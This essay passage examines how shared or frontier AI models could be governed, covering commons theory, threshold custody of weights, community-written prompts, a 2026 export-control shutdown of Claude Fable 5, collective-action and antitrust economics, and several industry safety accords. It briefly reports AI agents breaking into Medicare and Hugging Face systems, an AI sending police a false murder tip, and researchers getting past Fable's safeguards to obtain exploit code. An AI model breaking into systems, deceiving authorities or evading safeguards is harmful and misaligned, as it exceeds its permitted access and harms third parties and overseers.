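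Legal title is less useful by itself. Ostrom reported that in Edella Schlager's research on fisheries and Shui Yan Tang's on irrigation, the right to exclude others substantially affected how well users could manage a resource, while the right to sell it mattered much less. A joint board might own all the rights in a model but be unable to stop anyone from accessing it. Title helps mainly when a member breaks the rules in a country whose courts will order the member to stop.

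EuroHPC, a European body that buys supercomputers, divides decisions about them among different organisations. The European Union set it up in 2018, and more than 30 countries take part. Its governing board decides which machines to buy and which national centres will host them. For example, EuroHPC owns LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, and CSC, the Finnish national computing centre, operates it. EuroHPC awards half of LUMI's time to users from across Europe, and the countries that paid the rest of the cost, led by Finland, divide the other half among themselves.

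EuroHPC clearly divides decisions by subject. Supercomputer hours are easy to measure, and Finland can give its hours to weather research without asking EuroHPC's headquarters in Luxembourg. A shared model is harder to divide. Members could split time on the machines that run it in the same way, but they would need a single policy on whether the base model discusses lethal doses.

EuroHPC's authority is also limited to the machines. The company Silo AI and researchers at the University of Turku used LUMI to train Poro, a language model for Finnish and English, and then published its weights. EuroHPC's board has no vote on what people do with Poro. A consortium that wanted to govern models through a body like EuroHPC would have to attach conditions to the computing time, such as safety tests before release.

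### Dividing the key to the weights

Members can share a supercomputer by dividing its time, but they usually can't share a model by dividing its weights, because half of the weights is useless alone. They can instead encrypt the weights and divide the key. Under this arrangement, called threshold custody, machines can unlock the weights only if a set number of key holders agree, such as six of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan.

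The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three members should be able to recover it. Somebody picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each member one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two members can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. A member with only one point can draw lines through it that cross the axis anywhere. For a threshold of *k* members, the line becomes a curve

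*y* = *S* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹,

where *S* is the key and the other coefficients are random. It takes *k* points to determine such a curve. Real systems use enormous numbers and a kind of arithmetic that keeps only remainders, so that fewer than *k* shares give no clue to the key.

Splitting a key into shares greatly reduces the risk of theft. With five complete copies, each at a 2 per cent yearly risk, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 9.6 per cent. If five members hold shares of a key instead, and a thief needs three, the chance falls to about 1 in 13,000. The threshold also has to allow for members who are unreachable or unwilling. If each member is unavailable 10 per cent of the time, the group can act 99 per cent of the time when it needs three of its five members, but only 59 per cent of the time when it needs all five.

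These figures apply to a model in storage. The maintainer had the unencrypted weights when it trained the model, and the other members have to trust that it deleted them. Some chips can protect the weights while the model is running by decrypting them inside a protected area, and can prove to outsiders which software is running there. The members could send the key only to approved software and require it to renew the key daily. Threshold custody would then also work as a shutdown rule, because if renewal needs three of five members, any three who refuse can stop the model. However, researchers have broken several protections of this kind, usually with physical access to the machine, which the operator has.

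No developer of a frontier model has publicly said that it divides the keys to its model's weights among independent organisations. In 2025 Anthropic announced that two people had to authorise access to the weights of its most capable models, which protects the company against a rogue employee but gives outsiders no say. The best working precedent is the master key that protects the internet's system of domain names. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, keeps the key at two sites in the United States. Each site has seven trusted volunteers from around the world, and normally at least three must attend before staff can use the key. Staff use it about four times a year, whereas a popular model uses its weights every second.

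### Neighbourhood instructions for a city's AI

People with no share of the key can still influence a model through prompts, the written instructions that steer its answers. In *Prompt Commons*, Mushkani (2025) proposed that residents jointly write and maintain prompts for AI systems that advise city planners. Neighbourhoods would keep their own collections, which would feed into a citywide one. For a pilot in Montréal, members of groups such as disability advocates, seniors and immigrant organisations wrote 443 prompts, which the project expanded to 3,317 by paraphrasing and adding scenarios.

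Mushkani compared one person's strongly opinionated prompt with prompts from collections under three sets of rules. The open collection accepted anything from registered contributors except spam and unsafe material. The curated collection had quotas for different groups and topics, and a public checklist. The third added a minority veto, which let organisations representing particular groups flag a harmful output and have the prompt quarantined until a review.

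The model then had to choose between left-leaning, right-leaning and compromise answers to disputes about transport and public space. It chose the compromise 24 per cent of the time with the single author's prompt and 48 to 52 per cent of the time with the collections. The rules can't explain much of this difference, because the open collection had hardly any rules and the model chose the compromise about as often with it as with the others. A prompt from a less opinionated single author might have matched all the collections. A compromise is not always the best answer, and Mushkani accepts that a city may prefer a decisive prompt in an emergency.

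Community reviewers' ratings are somewhat better evidence for the stricter rules. Average satisfaction was 4.35 out of 7 with the single author, 4.92 with the curated collection and 5.48 with the veto. The average time to deal with a harmful output fell from 30.5 hours under open rules to 5.6 hours with the veto, but these incidents were synthetic, so the times don't show how fast real volunteers would respond. The pilot used only one language model. It also didn't compare nested collections with a single citywide one, so it didn't test whether nesting helps.

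The neighbourhoods would have little power over the city, which would recognise the collection only as an advisory resource. Mushkani suggests that they could temporarily withdraw their prompts in a "prompt strike" to make the system work less well, but also recommends publishing the prompts under Creative Commons licences, which authors can't revoke. A city that had saved copies could legally keep using them during the strike.

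### The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

A single maintainer also works under a higher authority. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it had to disable both models for every customer, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that evening.

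The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the fault grave and said Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic thought the fault was minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's later tests found several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

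Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export from then on. The department can send one without prior notice or public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners from every country. The letter also relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

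It is doubtful that either one covered ordinary users. Export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but Fable's users receive its answers, not its weights. Regulators had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible, but noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law didn't cover it. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

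Commerce lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it allowed named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, as Tech Policy Press reported. It removed the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to new models for testing and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

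This was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm advised businesses to find every internal tool that used Fable and switch it to something else. These businesses, the local operators, had no part in the decision. The government could not run Fable itself, but it could stop it because Anthropic is an American company subject to American law. Amazon had an unusual amount of influence because it had tested the model, invested in Anthropic and supplied some of its computing power.

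The order was an override with hardly any of the limits that make overrides tolerable. It had no expiry date, and the letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic later described the talks that ended it as having no rules, protocol or playbook, according to TechCentral. The company does want the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Other governments had no say, although their citizens lost access. Days after the order, Yann LeCun told a conference in Paris that governments were right to want sovereignty in AI, and recommended Tapestry's open base model as the way to get it, Maddyness reported.

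A consortium could protect itself against such an order by keeping working copies in several countries. The US government could then shut down the machines in Virginia but not those in Germany or India. Every host country would have to agree before the model stopped everywhere, which would be a great advantage if the order was a mistake but a serious danger if it was justified.

### Who acts first in an emergency?

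Critics of overlapping authority object that it blurs responsibility, so that in an emergency each body waits for another. Suppose a body that knows it is solely responsible acts on a real danger 90 per cent of the time. If three bodies share the duty, decide independently and stay equally alert, at least one will act 99.9 per cent of the time. But each may relax because it expects the others to act. If each acts with probability *q*, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *q*)³. When *q* is below about 54 per cent, the three bodies are less likely to respond than one body with sole responsibility.

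Overlap doesn't always cause such confusion. In 80 metropolitan areas with many police departments, Ostrom and colleagues rarely found more than one department providing the same service to the same residents. But police departments mostly have separate territories, whereas a dangerous model may be running in several members' data centres at once.

The Fable shutdown took only hours, and confusion didn't delay it. The order caused problems because it affected millions of people who weren't its target, and because nobody had settled in advance what evidence would justify a shutdown or what Anthropic had to do to end it. Clearer rules for restarting the model would therefore have helped more than a faster shutdown process.

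A charter could make whoever operates the machines the first to stop the model, using a halt system like OpenAI's. If the operator did nothing within an hour of a serious warning, the maintainer could order the stop, and after that any two board members could. The board would have three days to confirm or lift the stop, using tests the members had agreed on beforehand. Members with their own copies of the model would need someone on call day and night, because the operator wouldn't have access to their machines. The members would also have to share the cost of false alarms, since an operator that had to compensate its customers for every mistaken stop would be tempted to wait for more evidence.

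## Can a few rich firms govern a commons?

The leading AI companies seldom share models, but they all depend on the public's tolerance of AI, which one company can use up for the rest. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In November the Australian government announced plans to legislate safety and security duties for every frontier AI company operating in the country. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties", according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic and Google would have to follow rules that OpenAI's mistake helped bring about.

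Public tolerance is a shared resource, like Hardin's pasture, for the whole industry as well as for the members of one consortium. A badly controlled model could also harm the companies more directly, by damaging networks that all of them depend on. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer should act as if OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face had been its own, because milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

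Companies that agreed on rules to protect these shared interests would each still have the final say over their own model, so they would not be governing a model jointly. But they would need members to keep expensive promises, as Ostrom's communities did.

### From villages to an industry

The social scientist Paul Stern used the term "risk commons" for cases in which people share the risks of an emerging technology instead of a fishery or a forest. In *Design principles for global commons*, Stern (2011) concluded that most of Ostrom's findings carry over to such cases, but that her list of design principles needs some modification and elaboration. He also thought self-governing bodies outside government could add to the usual remedies of treaties, national regulation and intervention in market prices.

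Monitoring is the principle that most needs to change for AI. In an irrigation system, the people who watch for theft also lose water when it happens, so monitors who answer to the users have good reason to be strict. AI monitors who answered only to developers would be answering to the people who create the risk, so they would also have to answer to the people exposed to it. The principle of clear boundaries has a similar problem. The companies that build frontier models are easy to list, but a dangerous model could harm nearly everyone, and that many people can't all take part in governance directly.

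Ostrom and others had already asked whether lessons from villages apply to states. In 1995 she and Robert Keohane, a scholar of international relations, edited *Local Commons and Global Interdependence*, which compared the two settings. Neither villagers nor states can usually count on an outside authority to enforce their agreements. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, by the political scientist Michael McGinnis and Ostrom, argues that local and global commons often pose similar problems, and that the underlying logic is the same despite the difference in scale. It adds that a global arrangement is unlikely to last if it undermines local cooperation.

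Like states, AI companies include a few powerful ones with very different interests. But most of the leading companies are American, so unlike states, they are subject to courts and regulators. A government could enforce an agreement among them, replace it with a law, or prosecute them for making it.

### Which conditions the AI companies meet

In 2003 Thomas Dietz, Ostrom and Stern wrote in *Science* that a commons is easiest to govern when its users can monitor it with little effort, things change at a moderate pace, the users talk often and trust each other, they can keep outsiders away, and they support enforcement. The leading AI companies meet at least the condition of frequent contact. There are only a handful of them, their chief executives meet regularly, and some of their researchers have worked for more than one.

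Small numbers matter because of an argument that the economist Mancur Olson made in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A member will pay for something that benefits the whole group only if its own part of the benefit exceeds the cost. If the benefit to the group is *V*, the cost is *c* and the member's share is *s*, it will pay for the whole thing alone when

*sV* > *c*.

Suppose an incident-reporting system would cost 30 a year and bring the industry public trust worth 100 a year. A company with 40 per cent of the market would gain 40, so it would pay for the system by itself. If eight equal companies divided the market, each would gain 12.5, and none would pay unless the others did too. Olson therefore expected small groups, and groups with one very large member, to do better than large groups, but he also expected small members to let large members pay most of the cost. The largest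 AI developers have offered to fund common standards, but whoever funds an organisation usually has influence over it, so smaller companies may lose influence by letting the larger ones pay.

Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can also punish a broken promise later. Suppose they agree to develop new models more slowly. A company with a share *s* of the industry's profits receives *s* every quarter while the agreement lasts. If it secretly speeds up, it takes all the profits until the others notice, *L* quarters later. After that everybody races and nobody makes a profit. If *δ* is the value today of receiving 1 next quarter, keeping the agreement is worth *s*/(1 − *δ*) and breaking it is worth (1 − *δ*ᴸ)/(1 − *δ*). The company therefore keeps its promise if

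*s* ≥ 1 − *δ*ᴸ.

With *δ* = 0.9, an agreement among three equal companies would survive even if cheating stayed hidden for three quarters, while an agreement among eight would survive only if they noticed the cheating within one quarter. These figures shouldn't be taken literally, because real competition leaves some profit and market shares change, but they show why secrecy does more damage in a larger group.

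Unequal size is also a problem. A company with 60 per cent of the profits would keep the agreement even if it could cheat unnoticed for two years. A company with 15 per cent would keep it only if the others would notice cheating within a quarter, because it loses much less if the agreement ends. Leaders should therefore like slowdowns more than followers do. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was calling for restraint while Anthropic was ahead and preparing to go public. Karpf granted that the concern might be genuine, but a rival still has a reason to refuse.

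AI companies can also hide far more from one another than farmers on a canal can. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), OpenAI learned of the Medicare break-in in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later, OpenAI published a list of incidents that omitted the case. A company this slow to tell a victim is unlikely to tell its competitors sooner.

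Rapid change could also make cooperation harder to sustain. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In the example above, a company that expected the market to look very different within a year would care less about future profits. If *δ* fell to 0.8, even three equal companies could tolerate cheating that stayed hidden for at most one quarter. And if a company could gain a permanent lead before anyone noticed its cheating, no later punishment would deter it.

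Expulsion from a standards body is a weak threat to developers with their own frontier models, unless customers, insurers or governments require membership.

The most serious difficulty is that the companies wouldn't bear most of the harm. Hardin's herders all suffered when the grass ran out, so a rule that served the herders also protected the pasture. Suppose a safeguard would cost the AI companies 5, save them 3 in lost business, and save everyone else 50. The companies would be better off by 2 if they all agreed to skip it. Even with perfect monitoring and complete trust in one another, they could still make the wrong decision for the public. Liability can change this by making them pay for harm to others. If courts could make them pay even a tenth of the 50, the safeguard would save them 8 at a cost of 5, and they would adopt it.

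### What happened in other industries

Some rich companies have shared a literal common-pool resource. When several American oil companies had wells above the same reservoir, each gained by pumping before the others, although rapid pumping lowered the pressure and left oil in the ground. They could avoid this by letting one company run the whole field and dividing the income. The economists Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins found that in 1975 only 38 per cent of Oklahoma's oil and 20 per cent of Texas's came from fields run this way. All the companies stood to gain, but they couldn't agree on their shares, partly because each knew things about its own part of the reservoir that the others couldn't check. AI companies negotiating over who should slow down, and by how much, would have the same trouble checking one another's unreleased models.

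Nuclear power has a better record. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because they expected another accident at any plant to threaten them all. Its inspectors grade each plant. The grades stay private, but chief executives hear them in front of their peers, and the companies' insurer takes them into account. In 1987 the government regulator closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's directors, and the company's top executives soon left.

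The chemical industry tried something similar after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Its American trade association required members to adopt a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care, but at first it neither had outsiders check compliance nor expelled members who ignored the code. Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported in 2000 that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Dirtier companies may have joined to protect their reputations, which would explain some of the difference but wouldn't show that the scheme worked.

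The nuclear companies had inspectors, an insurer that cared about the results, and a regulator that could close a plant. Most were also regional monopolies at the time, so they could stop a plant for repairs without losing customers to competitors. An AI company that takes a model offline to fix it loses customers to other AI companies.

### When a safety agreement becomes a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to compete less, for example by fixing prices or limiting what they sell. Companies can enforce a safety rule more easily when there are few of them, they deal with each other repeatedly and they can spot cheating. The same conditions help them enforce an agreed price.

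A joint slowdown can be particularly hard to distinguish from a cartel. If three developers postpone better models for six months, their customers keep paying for the old ones, and the developers save money on training. The public gains overall if the delay prevents a disaster, but otherwise the companies have only restricted competition. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would also protect the established companies, because new ones could not afford to comply.

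American antitrust law limits what the companies may do together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing and agreed limits on output as illegal regardless of the justification, and weigh the benefits and harms of most other agreements. Companies may generally publish safety research together, design a common test, or agree on a format for incident reports. They may also jointly ask Congress for regulation, even if it would hurt their competitors. An agreement on release dates, or on how much computing power each may use for training, would be much riskier.

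Good intentions are a poor defence against an antitrust claim. In the 1970s an American society of professional engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978. It held that companies can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous, and left any exceptions to Congress. Amodei seems to have had this sort of problem in mind when he wrote that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support".

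Companies can use even a purely technical standard to shut out competitors. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where members rejected the proposal by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic pipes sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give the steel companies antitrust immunity. Members of an AI standards body would face the same temptation if they could vote on a test that open-weight models were bound to fail.

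A common standard may also discourage companies from doing better. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the collusion. The three had developed equipment to clean diesel exhaust, then agreed not to compete by cleaning it more thoroughly than the law required. If AI companies all promised one month of safety testing, those that would have tested for longer might stop there.

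Under a law Congress passed in 2004, a standards organisation that loses an antitrust case can pay actual damages instead of three times as much, provided it is open, balances different interests, and allows appeals. The protection doesn't extend to the companies taking part. Informal encouragement from officials gives no immunity, as the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 after oil companies argued that the government had known about their scheme to prop up petrol prices. AI companies that want to slow down together therefore need a statute, or at least a formal legal exemption, before they agree on anything resembling a limit on output.

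### Six plans since 2023

AI companies and governments have proposed or signed at least six sets of common rules.

| Plan | Who makes the rules | Who monitors | What a breach costs | Who is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | The member companies | The companies themselves | Nothing | xAI, among the major American developers |
| Hassabis's plan, July 2026 | A mostly independent board | The new body's own testers | Nothing at first, later exclusion from the American market | China and most other governments |
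| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | Each company, then companies in democracies, then states | Evaluators inside each company | Bad publicity, until governments legislate | China, until the last step |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Each company for itself | Its staff, an outside auditor and its own directors | Nothing in the accord | Microsoft, Amazon and any public authority |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned for around the end of 2026 | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Probably auditors that it certifies | Undecided in late September | Governments, and smaller developers such as Cohere |
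| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testers "where appropriate" | Apparently nothing | The United States, China, Google and Meta |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to promote safety research and develop shared tests and good practice, according to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. Under the plan in the Forum's *Our purpose*, the founders would set up the charter, funding and executive board themselves, and outsiders would sit on an advisory board. The founders then appointed a director, Chris Meserole, and launched a $10 million safety fund with several charities, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates*. The fund was less than a tenth of the cost of training GPT-4. The Forum can help a careful company learn from the others, but it cannot force any company to change careless practices.

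In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body. It would test the most powerful models for dangers such as hacking, deception and help with biological weapons. AI companies would pay for it, with backing from the American government. According to TechCentral, companies would at first volunteer their models up to 30 days before release. If the tests worked well, models from any country would have to pass them before being sold in the United States, though start-ups and academic projects would be exempt. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within about a day.

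Of the six, Hassabis's plan came closest to Ostrom's principles, with paid monitors, an independent majority on the board, and a penalty that could eventually be serious. But even the mandatory version wouldn't bind a Chinese developer that published its weights without selling anything in America, and African governments would have no say in which models reached their citizens. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, said that a standard without real penalties is only a suggestion. He pointed out that comparable international bodies for banking and money laundering worked because non-compliance carried such penalties.

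Meanwhile, the American government was writing its own rules in private. On 4 August the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others reviewed a framework for vetting frontier models. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. Companies that haven't seen the tests can't prepare for them, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone has passed.

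Amodei's essay of 12 September went beyond testing and asked companies to limit the pace of progress. Anthropic would begin by giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they could inspect how it trained models and report incidents. In the formula above, this would reduce *L*, the time that cheating stays hidden, and Anthropic could do this without anyone else's agreement. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and finally governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states.

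OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also supported pacing, but he thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new abilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Keeping models off the market would not have prevented the incident that worried Amodei most, because the model that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased research model.

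Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the idea an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The evaluators have since started work at Anthropic, but the company still chooses and pays some of them. *The American Conservative* reports that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that earned $200 million a year from one client would have a strong reason not to upset that client.

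### The White House accord of 29 September

Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The executives came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four duties for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

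- monitor what their models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, and stop them from hacking other systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them
- appoint an independent committee of directors to receive the reports and see that managers fix any problems.

The duties are sensible, and the outside auditor is an improvement for companies that had none. But each company carries out the duties separately. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), every company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely". The companies' only joint commitment is to meet and agree on standards. The accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI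 accord* points out, so each company could hire a different auditor to apply a different test. Nobody could then compare the results, even if the companies published them.

It also gives the reports to people with limited freedom to act on them. No public authority receives them or can punish a company for what they contain, as Görgen objects. The reports go no further than the company's own board. At Meta, where Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, members of the independent committee would depend on the person whose decisions they were supposed to check.

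Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended Trump's meeting with AI executives but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and mentioned a possible ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not name its members or specify its powers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

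The government soon asked for more than that. In October Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police and had improperly interacted with government websites. The White House responded that companies must report security incidents and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). This showed, within three weeks of the accord, that the government could add requirements to a voluntary agreement.

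### The companies' own authority and the Paris Call

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. In early October, it was unclear whether the authority would become part of the White House accord or exist alongside it.

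Hassabis's plan and this authority are both modeled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokerage firms fund and which polices them. But the law requires firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put them out of business, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission can overturn FINRA's decisions. The AI companies' version would copy the industry funding but leave out the compulsory membership and government oversight that make FINRA effective.

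FINRA's predecessor, a self-regulator, once failed badly at policing dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, even with government oversight. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that the dealers hardly ever quoted prices for some leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. The SEC censured the regulator in 1996 for its failure. An AI authority with three founders and no supervisor would find it even harder to discipline one of the three.

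On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Call improves on the White House accord because governments and companies from several countries signed the same text. But each company can decide when testing is appropriate, so there is little in the Call that anyone could breach. On 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts international discussions, published another set of principles at an event with King Charles III and the major AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *King Charles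 III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026).

### A step towards law or a substitute for it

Supporters of voluntary rules argue that companies can revise them quickly, while a statute might be out of date before it takes effect. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the White House accord a positive step in many ways. He adds that if a company publicly promises audits and doesn't carry them out, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue it for deceiving the public, a penalty the accord doesn't mention. That would work well against a company that never hired an auditor, but it would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust".

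Lawmakers can also copy voluntary rules. The accord's signers wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. The duties that Australia plans to impose, including independent evaluation, fast incident reports and published safety frameworks, resemble what some developers already do. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a plan to develop best practice with the industry that could later inform formal standards, though the institute doesn't seek to make anything compulsory itself. In the US House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would provide for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier models.

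Some of the companies say they want such laws. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies could let AI improve itself. According to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), states could go further than the federal law in most areas, and complying with it wouldn't protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but thinks even Anthropic's best practices remain woefully inadequate, so a law modelled on what the most careful company already does might still be too weak.

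The opposite reading is that governments will treat the companies' rules as a reason to do nothing. Wheeler warned that a process limited to the companies would give governments "cover to appear to be doing something". Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised self-regulation in the week before the White House meeting. The order of events only partly supports this reading. The three companies turned to self-regulation after asking for federal oversight and failing to get it, so self-regulation didn't cause the government's inaction, though it could prolong it.

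A more practical reason to doubt the voluntary rules is that the companies disagree about the central question of who, if anyone, should review models before release. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the published positions of five of them. Anthropic wants a government agency that can block a dangerous release. Google proposes an industry-funded organisation under government supervision, with developers certifying their own models. Meta rejects any review before release, and Zuckerberg has argued that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month.

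If companies with such different views must all consent to a standard, it will probably be whatever the least willing one accepts. Suppose six companies would agree to at most 90, 60, 30, 30, 14 and 0 days of outside testing before a release. A rule that needed everyone's consent would require no testing. Four of the six could pass a 30-day rule by majority vote, but the other two could leave the group. Amodei made much the same point in September, writing that regulation is the most effective way to slow development because it also covers companies that won't cooperate.

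The companies know more than legislators about how to test a model, so a law could adopt their technical standards but not let them choose their own auditors. Anthropic itself has proposed assigning auditors to companies at random. Under that rule, a developer would still pay for its audit, but it couldn't pick a lenient auditor or drop one that had found a serious fault.
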